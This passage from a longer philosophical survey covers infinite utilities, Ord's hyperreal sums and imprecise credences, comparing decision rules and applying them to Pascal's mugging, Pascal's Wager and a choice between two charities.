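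Chen and Rubio use an example to argue that a very large finite utility cannot always replace an infinite one. Theresa is choosing between two gods, Odin and Ra, who each offer a salvation worth ω. Her credences are 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra. She values every dollar equally, yet no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. If salvation had any finite value for her, enough money would change her mind, so finite utilities cannot represent her preferences. The example shows that someone could have infinite utilities, but it gives other agents no reason to adopt them.

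### Ord's hyperreal sums

Chen and Rubio's theory covers only finitely many states, so it does not apply to the St. Petersburg game. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a method for evaluating infinite sums, such as that game's expectation. The method treats the sequence of running totals as a hyperreal number instead of taking its limit. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + …, they are 2, 4, 6, …, so the sum is 2ω.

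To value the St. Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions of the prizes in order of size. Counting only prizes of up to 1 unit gives a total of 0, counting those of up to 2 gives 1, and counting those of up to 4 gives 2. For every whole number in turn, the totals are:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The nth total is log₂ n, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. Ord calls this a "lesser infinity", because it is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω. A half chance of playing the game is worth half as much as playing it, as it should be. But a 10^-16 chance of a payoff of ω is worth more than the game, since 10^-16 × ω is greater than log₂ ω.

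This last result depends on how the agent arranges the sum. Adding the contributions toss by toss instead gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω, which makes the game better than a 10^-16 chance of ω. Ord's order follows the standard formula for an average, which sums over the possible values. One drawback is that if the bank doubles every prize, the value of the game is 2 units short of double. Ord suggests it may be better to sum over probabilities from 0 to 1, with the outcomes in order of increasing utility, so that doubling every prize would double the value.

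The method can also value payoffs that last forever, but the infinite number it gives for the mugger's promise depends on the unit of time used in the sum. An endless life worth 1 unit a day is worth ω when summed by day, and losing the first day reduces this to ω − 1. Summed by hour, at 1/24 of a unit an hour, the same life is worth ω/24. If the agent's credence in the promise is 1/ω, the expected return is 1 unit using the daily sum and about 0.04 using the hourly sum. Ord acknowledges that he has no principled reason yet for using ω as the unit of infinity.

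Some sums depend on the arbitrary rule used to build the hyperreals. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the rule makes the odd positions decisive, and −ω/2 if it makes the even ones decisive. Ord treats it as indeterminate whether this sum is positive.

Another problem is that the agent values a St. Petersburg ticket at an infinite amount, although every possible prize is finite. If it trades a guaranteed outcome worth log₂ ω for the ticket, it will certainly regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that agents should give up the principle that a gamble can never be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, at least when infinities are involved.

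The paper also sketches a way to assign infinitesimal probabilities to endless chance processes. Ord continues the run of heads to time ω, much as Bottazzi and Katz do with H tosses. At one toss a second, the run has a probability of roughly 2^-ω. Multiplying this by a payoff of ω gives an infinitesimal expected value, so a finite agent should not give up 1 unit for the gamble. But the method requires a process with known chances and a unit of time, so it can't determine what credence to have in a mugger's promise.

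Ord says his theories are fanatical, in the sense that any positive real-valued chance of an infinitely valuable outcome is better than every finitely valuable one. They also create new cases of fanaticism among gambles with only finite prizes. Some of these gambles have an expected value of √ω, and any such chance of playing one is better than playing the St. Petersburg game for certain. There are infinitely many further levels between √ω and ω, and any such chance of playing a gamble at one level is better than playing a gamble at a lower level for certain.

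Ord doubts that any solution to fanaticism depends on how agents treat infinity, since Bostrom's mugger needs only finite payoffs. Ord's method does weaken one common argument for bounding utility, that unbounded utilities lead to infinite expectations an agent cannot compare. But an agent that can compare them and has a credence of 10^-16 in a payoff of ω has to prefer that gamble to every finite good.

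## Imprecise credences and the rules for acting on them

So far, every agent's credence in a proposition has been a single real or infinitesimal number. Hájek and Jackson ask for the probability that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people would give an answer as precise as 0.6432, and many could not even say whether the probability is above or below 0.5. An agent in this position can instead have an imprecise credence, which covers a range of numbers.

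### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent an agent's state of belief. Each function in the set assigns every proposition a precise probability. A proposition's lower probability is the greatest lower bound of the probabilities these functions assign it, and its upper probability is the least upper bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a complete set of opinions.

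Suppose an agent's credal set has three members, which assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to tuna. The lower probability of tuna is 0.2 and the upper probability is 0.9. The same members assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to "no tuna", so the lower probability of "no tuna" is 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.8.

The range omits some of the information in the set. For example, all three members might give rice a higher probability than tuna, even if the two ranges overlap. On the standard view, which Vallinder sets out in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, an agent is determinately more confident in one proposition than another only if every member gives the first a higher probability.

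Precise credences can lead to imprecise ones. If an agent has a credence of 10^-8 in each of two propositions but no idea how they are related, its credence that both are true could be anything from 0 to 10^-8. It is 10^-16 only if the two are independent.

### The case for imprecision

James Joyce argued in 2005 that imprecise credences are the right response to unspecific evidence, not just a concession to human psychology. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example of such evidence before arguing against the view. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. More computing power would not help you estimate how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, because the evidence itself doesn't seem to support 54% over 18% or 91%.

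Vallinder illustrates Joyce's 2010 version of the argument with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first has fifty black marbles and fifty white, so a credence of 0.5 in drawing black is clearly right. The second has black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. The agent knows nothing about the colours in the third. If it divides its credence equally there, its credence in black is 0.5 when the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 when they are the eleven basic colours named in English. Joyce thinks any precise credence for the second or third urn would go beyond the evidence.

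Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can call for imprecise credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2012 that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that agents with limited computing capacity need not have one. Either view would allow a finite agent to use a credal set.

A credal set can also be too precise, since an agent that cannot justify a credence of 0.6432 may be no better at justifying a lower probability of exactly 0.2. Elga mentions that the range could have vague boundaries. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, suggests a fuzzy set, to which a probability function can belong to some degree.

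### Two things that imprecision is not

An agent that is unsure of a probability may still have a precise credence. In another of Joyce's examples, someone picks a coin at random from an urn of biased coins. For every coin with a chance x of landing heads, the urn has another with a chance of 1 − x. The chosen coin could have any bias, but the agent's credence in heads should be exactly 0.5, because the biases balance. An agent with a probability distribution over probabilities can average them. A credal set has no weights on its members, so it doesn't determine an average.

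An imprecise probability also differs from an undefined one. If the probability of tuna is undefined, so is the expected utility of a bet on it, and Hájek and Jackson point out that nothing can be greater than an undefined quantity, not even infinity. An agent whose credal set includes every probability of tuna from 0 to 1 can still compare some options. It prefers a bet that pays $2 if there is tuna and $1 otherwise over a sure 50 cents, because the bet's expected value is at least $1 under every probability in the set.

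### Five rules and a bet on tuna

When the members disagree about which act has the highest expected utility, the agent needs a further rule. Suppose a friend offers the agent with the three-member set two bets, and it can take one or neither. Betting for tuna wins $6 if the neighbour has some and loses $4 if not. Betting against tuna wins $6 if the neighbour has none and loses $4 otherwise. The agent values every dollar equally.

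| | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.3 | Member with 0.9 | Lowest value | Halfway between lowest and highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet for | −2 | −1 | 5 | −2 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Bet against | 4 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five main rules all give different results:

- Maximality permits an act unless some rival has higher expected utility on every member. It permits all three options, since neither bet is better than nothing on every member, and neither bet is always better than the other.
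- E-admissibility permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one member. It permits either bet but forbids taking neither, because one of the bets is worth more than 0 on each member.
- Gamma-maximin ranks acts by their lowest expected utility, so the agent takes neither bet.
- A weighted mix of best and worst cases adds a share of the highest expected utility to the remaining share of the lowest. With equal shares, the agent bets for tuna.
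- Averaging over the set gives each member a weight. With equal weights, the agent bets against tuna.

Mogensen calls E-admissibility the "liberal rule", although it can forbid acts that maximality permits. The two rules agree when there are only two options, but with three or more, maximality can permit an act that no credence function in the set ranks first. Mogensen counts this as a fault in maximality, but still finds the rule plausible because it doesn't impose a preference where the credence functions disagree.

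Under maximality, having no preference between two bets is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose the bet on tuna if the friend added ten cents to its prize. Here each bet would still have the higher expected value on some member, so both would remain permissible. If the friend let the agent toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, that plan would be worth $1 on every member, so even maximality would forbid taking neither.

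The last two rules need weights that the credal set does not supply. An agent that puts less than 2/7 of the weight on the best case takes neither bet. Averaging also depends on how the agent weights the members of the set. If the set contained every probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and the agent weighted them equally, the average would be 0.55 and the agent would bet for tuna instead. An agent that knew the right weights could have used them to form a precise credence.

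Gamma-maximin can explain a common pattern of choices that precise credences cannot. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". With precise credences, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies that it is less probable. Gamma-maximin favors both choices, because red has a chance of 1/3 while blue might have none, and "not red" has a chance of 2/3 while "not blue" might have only 1/3. Some later experiments suggest that this pattern is less common than once thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a different explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

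### Updating member by member

To update a credal set, the agent applies Bayes' theorem to each member separately. Suppose it finds an empty tuna can in the neighbour's bin, and under every member this is nine times as probable if there is more tuna in the pantry as it is if there is not. The members' probabilities that there is more tuna rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to about 0.69, 0.79 and 0.99. Betting for tuna now has the highest expected utility under every member, so all five rules recommend it.

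Evidence can also widen the range, an effect called dilation. In Roger White's 2010 puzzle, the agent knows nothing about some proposition X. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, which lands with "X" showing. Before the toss, every member gave heads a probability of 1/2. A member that gives X a probability of 0.9 now gives heads 0.9 too, since the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. If the members' probabilities for X run from 0 to 1, so do their new probabilities for heads.

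The same range would have resulted if "not X" had landed face up. White objects that if an agent knows its credence will become imprecise whatever it sees, its credence should already be imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the two resulting sets differ even though they have the same range. The member that moves to 0.9 on seeing "X" would have moved to 0.1 on seeing "not X", so its original 1/2 is the average of its two possible later values. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agent can still have less guidance after looking at the coin than before.

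### Belief inertia

If a credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, finite evidence can never narrow it. Updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. It shifts the probabilities in between, but together they still cover the whole range.

Removing the members at exactly 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the set contains every probability above 0 and below 1, and the agent sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million.

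| Member's probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.999 |
| 10^-6 | 0.5 |
| 10^-9 | 0.001 |
| 10^-12 | 10^-6 |

The probability is now much higher for every member in the table, but other members of the set started even lower. If the likelihood ratio is L, then for any small positive number r, a member with prior odds below r/L will have posterior odds below r. The lower probability therefore stays at zero after any finite amount of evidence. This is true of any set whose probabilities reach down to zero, even if its upper probability is low. An agent with a range from 0 to 0.1 can still learn from evidence, because the upper probability can rise.

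Joyce noticed the problem in the case of a coin of unknown bias. Suppose it lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. One credence function in the set may change as little as if it were already based on a billion tosses with 10% heads, so its probability for heads on the next toss rises only from 0.1 to about 0.1000008. Other functions in the set change just as little from every other starting value, so the range of probabilities remains as wide as before.

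Joyce accepts this result, but Vallinder argues that it is far more widespread than Joyce realised. If the evidence alone determines the set, an agent with almost no evidence has to start with a set containing nearly every probability function, and almost all of the agent's beliefs will be inert.

An agent can avoid this problem by starting with a narrower set of priors. The statistician Peter Walley observed that sets which leave out only the most extreme priors can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the lowest prior is 10^-12, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10^15 raises the lower probability to 0.999. But the agent has to choose that lower bound, and Vallinder concludes that the choice of starting set must be largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage over choosing a precise prior.

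### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another proposal, inspired by work by Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, is to discard members that assigned the observed evidence an extremely low probability. For example, the agent could drop any member that assigned the evidence less than a hundredth of the probability that the best member did. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, a member on which the chance of heads is certain to be 0.1 would have assigned the evidence a probability about 10^763 times smaller than a member on which it is certain to be 0.9, so the agent would drop the first member.

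The agent has to choose the cutoff, and the result can depend on when the agent applies it. Suppose the first three tosses land tails. The member with a 0.9 chance of heads gave this a probability of 0.001, and the member with a 0.1 chance gave it 0.729. An agent that checks after every toss drops the first member, although it would have been far better than the second after 1,000 tosses. The agent can avoid this by keeping discarded members in memory and reassessing them, but this takes more memory and computing time.

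Discarding also does little for hypotheses that every member considers very improbable. Suppose the members' probabilities for a hypothesis run from 0 to 10^-12 and the evidence favors it by a likelihood ratio of a million. The members differ by about one part in a million in how well they predicted the evidence, so the agent drops none of them and the lower probability stays at zero.

A more basic problem is that discarding members of the credal set conflicts with Joyce's reason for using such sets. If the set should contain every probability function that the evidence allows, the agent needs a reason to exclude a member that predicted the evidence badly but could still be right. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which imprecise credences seem to conflict with the idea that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, and escaping inertia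 seems to create further conflicts with that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody has worked out the discarding rule in enough detail.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose an agent's credence in a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers the agent Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B.

| | H is true | H is false | Value if H has probability 10% | Value if H has probability 80% |
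|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 12.50 | −5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −7.50 | 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and its opinion about H won't change between them. An agent with a precise credence takes A if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. But if the agent applies maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately, both bets are optional, so it may refuse both, although taking both would gain $5 for certain. Elga thinks this is clearly irrational, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise credences.

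Elga considers several rules that would prevent it. Under the midpoint rule, the agent bets as if its credence were the middle of its range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true must then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague for a precise credence, it is also too vague for a precise price.

The agent could instead narrow its credence when it acts. Refusing Bet A would reduce the range to 60–80%, and the agent would then take Bet B. But by the same rule, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket should become more confident of rain because they put on the poncho.

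The agent could instead plan to take B if it refuses A, or treat the sequence of two refusals as irrational even though each is permissible. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who has refused A and is now considering B. She faces the same possible gains and losses as if she had never been offered A, and she has no desire to keep to plans for their own sake. Elga argues that her earlier refusal therefore cannot make it irrational to refuse B.

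### Replies to Elga

Jake Chandler and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that Elga had overlooked a rule that works, gamma-maximin. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) accepts that this rule escapes his argument if the agent thinks ahead. Once the agent has taken A, adding B guarantees $5, whereas keeping A alone might be worth as little as −$5, so it will take B. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too, because B alone might be worth as little as −$7.50. The first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so the agent takes both bets. The agent also passes the Sally test, since it refuses B after refusing A and would refuse B if nobody had offered A.

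Thinking ahead does not help an agent that uses maximality. Bet B remains optional whether or not the agent has taken bet A, so the agent cannot count on gaining the $5.

However, Gamma-maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid information. In White's coin example, the agent values a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails at $2.50 before looking at the coin. It knows that if it looks, the bet's value will range from −$10 to $15 whichever side is up, and it will refuse the bet. It should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. An agent with precise credences would never pay to avoid free evidence about a bet.

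The correction also reports that Sarah Moss showed that an agent using the midpoint rule does not always bet like one with precise credences, contrary to what Elga had said. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and the agent's set contains three probability functions, each of which assigns probability 1 to a different horse winning. Each horse's probability then ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. The agent will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on each horse, spending $1.50 to get back $1.

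Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Isaac Levi held that an agent need not act on the same probability function in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld replied to a remark that someone who refuses both sides of a bet at favourable odds is a coward by saying that "cowards may be rational". In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

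These replies are convincing for an agent that has no preference about either bet. They are less convincing when the agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and that taking both is better than refusing both, whatever happens. But even if Elga is right, his conclusion is about perfect rationality. He allows that a rule like gamma-maximin might correctly describe how a non-ideal agent should act on its imprecise credences, so his argument doesn't rule out the use of a credal set by a finite agent.

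Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, agrees with Elga's conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. That argument starts from people's unawareness of many possible outcomes and relies on imprecise credences. Grilo links to Elga's correction, but the correction weakens this reason for dismissing the argument. Gamma-maximin rules out refusing both bets, so a defender of precise credences also has to show that the rule's other consequences, such as paying to avoid information, are unacceptable.

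Moss replies differently, by comparing imprecise credences to moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two duties can identify with one and act on it without deciding that the other has no force. Similarly, an agent can identify with one member of its credal set for a given decision and maximise expected utility on that member, while its credence stays imprecise. If it refuses A because it identifies with a probability of 70% for H, it should take B, which has an expected value of $7.50 at that probability. It can refuse both only if it changes its mind about which member to identify with. People sometimes change their minds about a dilemma without new evidence, and Moss uses this to explain why intuitions about Elga's case conflict.

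This avoids Elga's objection to narrowing, because putting on a poncho no longer changes the agent's credences about rain. It fits Ellsberg's urn less well, because no single member supports both of the common choices, and an agent that wants to make both has to switch members between them. An agent that sticks with one member acts as an agent with that precise credence would, so it pays the mugger if that member gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16.

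## Whether imprecise credences block fanatical decisions

Suppose the agent in the standard mugging has a credal set whose probabilities for the mugger's promise run from 10^-20 to 10^-12. The break-even probability of 10^-18 is inside this range, so giving up 1 unit for a promised 10^18 has negative expected utility on some members of the set and positive expected utility on others, from −0.99 at the lowest probability to 999,999 at the highest.

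Maximality and E-admissibility both permit either act. Under gamma-maximin, the agent must refuse, because paying could be worth as little as −0.99 and refusing is worth 0. A weighted mix of the best and worst cases favours paying if the best case gets more than about a millionth of the weight. An agent that averages over the range, with equal weight on every probability in it, values the deal at about 500,000 units and so pays.

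### A lower probability above zero

The mugger can end the disagreement by promising more.

| Promised payoff | Value of paying, lowest member | Value of paying, highest member | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | just above −1 | −0.99 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10^18 | −0.99 | 999,999 | Either | Refuse |
| 10^22 | 99 | about 10^10 | Pay | Pay |

When the promised amount exceeds 10^20 units, paying has positive expected value under every member of the set. At 10^22 units, the deal is worth 99 even under the member with the lowest credence in the promise, the same as a promise of 10^18 is worth to an agent with a precise credence of 10^-16. Any rule that follows the members when they all agree then requires the agent to pay.

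If the lower probability is a, a promise of more than 1/a units will make the agent give up 1 unit. Widening the range downwards lowers a, so the mugger has to promise more, but he can easily do that. If the lower probability stays above some fixed positive number however much he promises, a large enough promise will still lead the agent to make the fanatical choice.

### A lower probability of zero

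A credal set can assign the promise a lower probability of zero even if every member assigns it a positive probability. Suppose the members' probabilities are 10^-12, 10^-13, 10^-14 and so on without end. Each member satisfies regularity with respect to the promise because its probability is above zero. But no positive number is below all of these probabilities, so their greatest lower bound, which is the lower probability, is zero.

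For any finite payoff the mugger promises, some member of the set assigns the promise too small a probability to make paying worthwhile. If he promises 10^100 units, paying has an expected value of −0.9 under the member that assigns the promise a probability of 10^-101. If he promises 3↑↑↑↑3, paying still has a negative expected value under members that assign a probability below 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Maximality therefore never requires the agent to pay when the promised payoff is finite.

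However, maximality doesn't forbid paying either. Once the promise exceeds 10^12 units (one over the upper probability), paying has the higher expected utility under the highest probability in the set, so the agent may pay. It may also buy the promise for 1 unit and then sell it for half a unit, because the promise's expected utility is more than 1 under some probabilities in the set and less than half under others. Each trade is permissible on its own, but an agent that makes both loses half a unit for certain.

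Gamma-maximin forbids paying, because the greatest lower bound of the expected utilities of paying is −1 at every finite payoff. A rule that uses a weighted mix of the best and worst cases still permits it. If the best case has a weight of one in a million, the agent pays for any promise above 10^18 units, and a smaller weight only raises that threshold.

Rethink Priorities mentions a different view, which Susanna Rinard proposed in 2015. On this view, when the members disagree, it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible. The agent then has no determinate duty to pay the mugger and no determinate permission to refuse.

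None of this affects the bank's offer. Every member assigns the same probability to fifty-three heads in a row, so the offer has the same expected utility under all of them, and all these rules require the agent to stake its unit.

### May the range include zero?

Much of the debate about zero lower probabilities concerns Pascal's Wager. In *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, Hájek (2000) suggests treating the many positive credences that Pascal's argument was meant to cover as one person's imprecise opinion. If that person's range includes zero, one probability function in the credal set assigns zero probability to God's existence. On that function, the expected utility of wagering for God is just the value of a religious life in a world without God. If a life without religion would be better in such a world, wagering has lower expected utility than not wagering on this function but higher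 expected utility on the others, so rationality does not require the person to wager.

To resist Pascal's wager in this way, an agent needs a range that includes exactly 0, but it can resist any mugger who promises a finite prize without one. Suppose the range contains every number above 0 and below 1/100, but not 0 itself. If salvation is worth ∞, every member gives wagering an infinite expected utility, so maximality requires the agent to wager. The same range would never require the agent to pay a mugger for a finite promise.

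In *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2018) considers a person whose credence in God is vague over the interval (0, 1/100). According to Hájek and Jackson, she argues that if God's existence is contingent, a defender of the Wager can answer Hájek by extending regularity to imprecise credences, so that the range for a contingent proposition cannot include zero.

Most philosophers of religion, however, think that God's existence is either necessary or impossible. Regularity allows a credence of zero in an impossible proposition, so Hájek and Jackson suggest that the range might reasonably include both 0 and 1. But they also caution that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet someone who has seen no proof either way should not be certain of the answer.

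In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva compares what five decision rules imply for the Wager. Three are maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin. The fourth ranks acts by their highest expected utility, and the fifth forbids an act only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some rival. All five require wagering if the lower probability of God's existence is above zero.

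If the range of probabilities for God's existence includes zero, only the fourth rule still requires wagering whatever the finite utilities are. Maximality and E-admissibility permit a person not to wager if, in a world without God, life without religion is at least as good as a religious life. Neiva thinks we would need empirical evidence about happiness to know whether it is, whereas Pascal's original argument did not need this comparison. In the mugging, the corresponding condition always holds, because an agent that pays for a false promise is 1 unit worse off. Neiva argues, however, that rationality forbids a lower probability of zero for God's existence.

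Hájek and Jackson describe a possible compromise in which the lower end of the range is infinitesimal, so the range excludes zero and satisfies regularity. For any finite promise, paying has an expected value of almost exactly −1 under the lowest credence, so maximality never requires the agent to pay. For an infinite promise, paying may still have positive expected value under every credence in the range if the promise is large enough to offset the infinitesimal. The agent therefore has to decide which infinitesimal to use, just as it would with a precise credence.

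### The cost of never having to pay

If an agent's lower probability is zero, maximality permits it to keep refusing the mugger after any evidence with a finite likelihood ratio. Suppose the mugger opens a gap in the sky, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of a billion. The upper probability rises from 10^-12 to about 10^-3, so maximality now permits the agent to pay for a promise of little more than 1,000 units. But the lower probability stays at zero because of belief inertia, so maximality still permits the agent to refuse a promise of any finite size.

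An agent with a lower probability of 10^-20 can learn to trust the mugger, and after strong enough evidence it would have to pay 1 unit for a promise of 2.

In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (2003), Duncan calls the first kind of agent dogmatic. Hájek calls someone whose credence in God ranges from zero to some higher number a "skeptical agnostic", but Duncan thinks "dogmatic agnostic" would be more accurate. Duncan is not a believer but can imagine evidence that would make him one, such as a booming voice from above followed by either the parting of a sea, with many witnesses and some cameras present, or a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky. He also objects that someone with such a range would refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

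These objections are strongest against gamma-maximin, which would make the agent refuse the penny bet both before and after the sea parted. Under maximality, the agent's options can change, because its upper probability responds to evidence. If that probability is above one in 10 billion, the agent may take the bet. But maximality still has the problem that it always permits the agent to refuse, even when the evidence would convince almost anyone else.

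An infinitesimal lower end of the credence interval does not solve this problem for a finite agent, because ordinary evidence leaves the lower end infinitesimal and the agent may still refuse every promise of a finite payoff.

A better option may be to let the lower probability shrink as the promise grows. Suppose the most sceptical member assigns a promise of N units a probability of about 1/N², which makes its expected return from paying about 1/N. The lower probability is then positive for every promise, but the size of a promise alone never makes paying mandatory. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, the agent must pay 1 unit for a promise of a million, provided the other members are less sceptical. It may still refuse a promise of 10^18, because the most sceptical member's expected return is then only about a billionth of a unit.

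This agent in effect gives a steep leverage penalty to one member of its credal set. It has to show only that the evidence does not rule the penalty out, which is easier than showing that the penalty is correct, as an agent with a precise credence must. But if the set can include any prior that the evidence does not rule out, it may also have to include priors that never respond to evidence, and then the inertia returns.

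### Threats

Under gamma-maximin, the agent refuses every promise whose lower probability is zero, but it is much less protected from threats. Suppose the mugger threatens to take 10^18 units from the agent unless it pays him 1, and that paying would remove the risk completely. The agent's probability for the threat ranges from 0 to 10^-12. Paying has an expected value of −1 at every probability in this range. Refusing has an expected value of 0 at the lowest probability and −1,000,000 at the highest, so the agent should pay under gamma-maximin.

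Gamma-maximin requires an agent to pay whenever the upper probability of the threatened loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the cost of paying. The lower probability makes no difference. Duncan derives the same condition for versions of the Wager in which God punishes non-believers. If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as mistaken belief, gamma-maximin permits non-belief only if the upper probability of God's existence is at most 1 in 1,000. If the punishment is infinite, gamma-maximin rules out non-belief at any positive upper probability.

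Duncan also considers minimax regret, a rule that picks the act with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which an act's expected utility falls short of its best rival's. In the standard mugging, for an agent whose credences range from 0 to 10^-12, the maximum regret is 1 unit for paying and 999,999 for refusing, so the agent pays. The table compares the rules for promises and threats of V units, using the same range and a cost of 1 unit. Under all four rules, the agent refuses when V is below 10^12.

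| Rule | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | May pay above 10^12, never has to | May pay above 10^12, never has to |
| Gamma-maximin | Never pays | Pays above 10^12 |
| Equal mix of best and worst cases | Pays above 2 × 10^12 | Pays above 2 × 10^12 |
| Minimax regret | Pays above 2 × 10^12 | Pays above 2 × 10^12 |

Gamma-maximin treats promises and threats differently because it rejects whichever act has the lower minimum expectation. That act is paying when the mugger makes a promise and refusing when he makes a threat, so a mugger who knows that his victim uses gamma-maximin should make threats.

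Restricting gamma-maximin to the cases where it seems most reasonable would not prevent fanatical decisions. Duncan cites John Rawls's three conditions for choosing by the worst case: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst case of the chosen act is satisfactory, and the worst cases of the rejected acts are intolerable. A promise does not meet the third condition, since the worst result of paying is the loss of 1 unit. A large enough threat meets all three. The conditions therefore support gamma-maximin when it requires paying a threatening mugger, but not when it requires refusing a promise.

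A rival threat can reverse the decision. If the agent also thinks that someone might punish it for paying, it multiplies each threat's upper probability by its size and acts to avoid the threat with the larger product. An agent that keeps thinking of worse threats can keep changing its mind, as an agent with precise credences does when it keeps thinking of hypotheses with larger payoffs.

### Two charities

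Maximality treats promises and threats alike and never requires an agent whose lower probability is zero to pay. But the same permissiveness affects choices that don't involve muggers. Mogensen compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it achieved something as good as saving a young child's life for every $757 to $3,197 it spent. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, such as a day fighting crime beside an actor dressed as Batman, at an average cost of about $7,500.

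Mogensen argues that if a donor who wants only to do the most good has credences as imprecise as our evidence, maximality permits either donation, even though the choice seems easy. He reasons that the indirect effects matter far more than the direct ones and are much harder to predict. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Studies disagree about the size of this effect. A larger population may damage the environment but may also produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

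Very small changes in the risk of extinction can outweigh the direct effects. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom in which reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change of 10^-16 in the probability of extinction is worth at least one life. By GiveWell's most favourable figure, $7,500 worth of bed nets does as much good as saving about ten lives. If the nets raise the risk of extinction by 10^-14 more than a granted wish does, according to one probability function in the donor's credal set, then giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on that function.

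Mogensen accepts that he cannot prove a rational donor's credences must be this spread out, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of which probability functions a body of evidence allows. He relies instead on the intuition that our evidence about the long-term effects is very ambiguous. He claims only that we cannot rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he does not know of a decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to both the long-term future and our uncertainty.

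E-admissibility might be less permissive when there are more than two charities. A probability function on which overpopulation is likely to cause a disaster would probably rank a family planning charity above Make-A-Wish. If every function in the set ranks some other charity above Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, while maximality may still permit it. Mogensen is unsure whether there are enough alternatives with reliable effects for that to be the case. He also expects that maximality would not require donors to support projects aimed directly at the long-term future, since there is little evidence that these achieve their aims.

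The example shows that tiny probabilities of vast payoffs can still affect the choices of an agent who uses maximality. They can prevent ten saved lives from making one charity better than another, whereas with precise credences they can determine which charity is best. A donor who wants to avoid both results needs a reason other than imprecise credences to leave out the remote effects.

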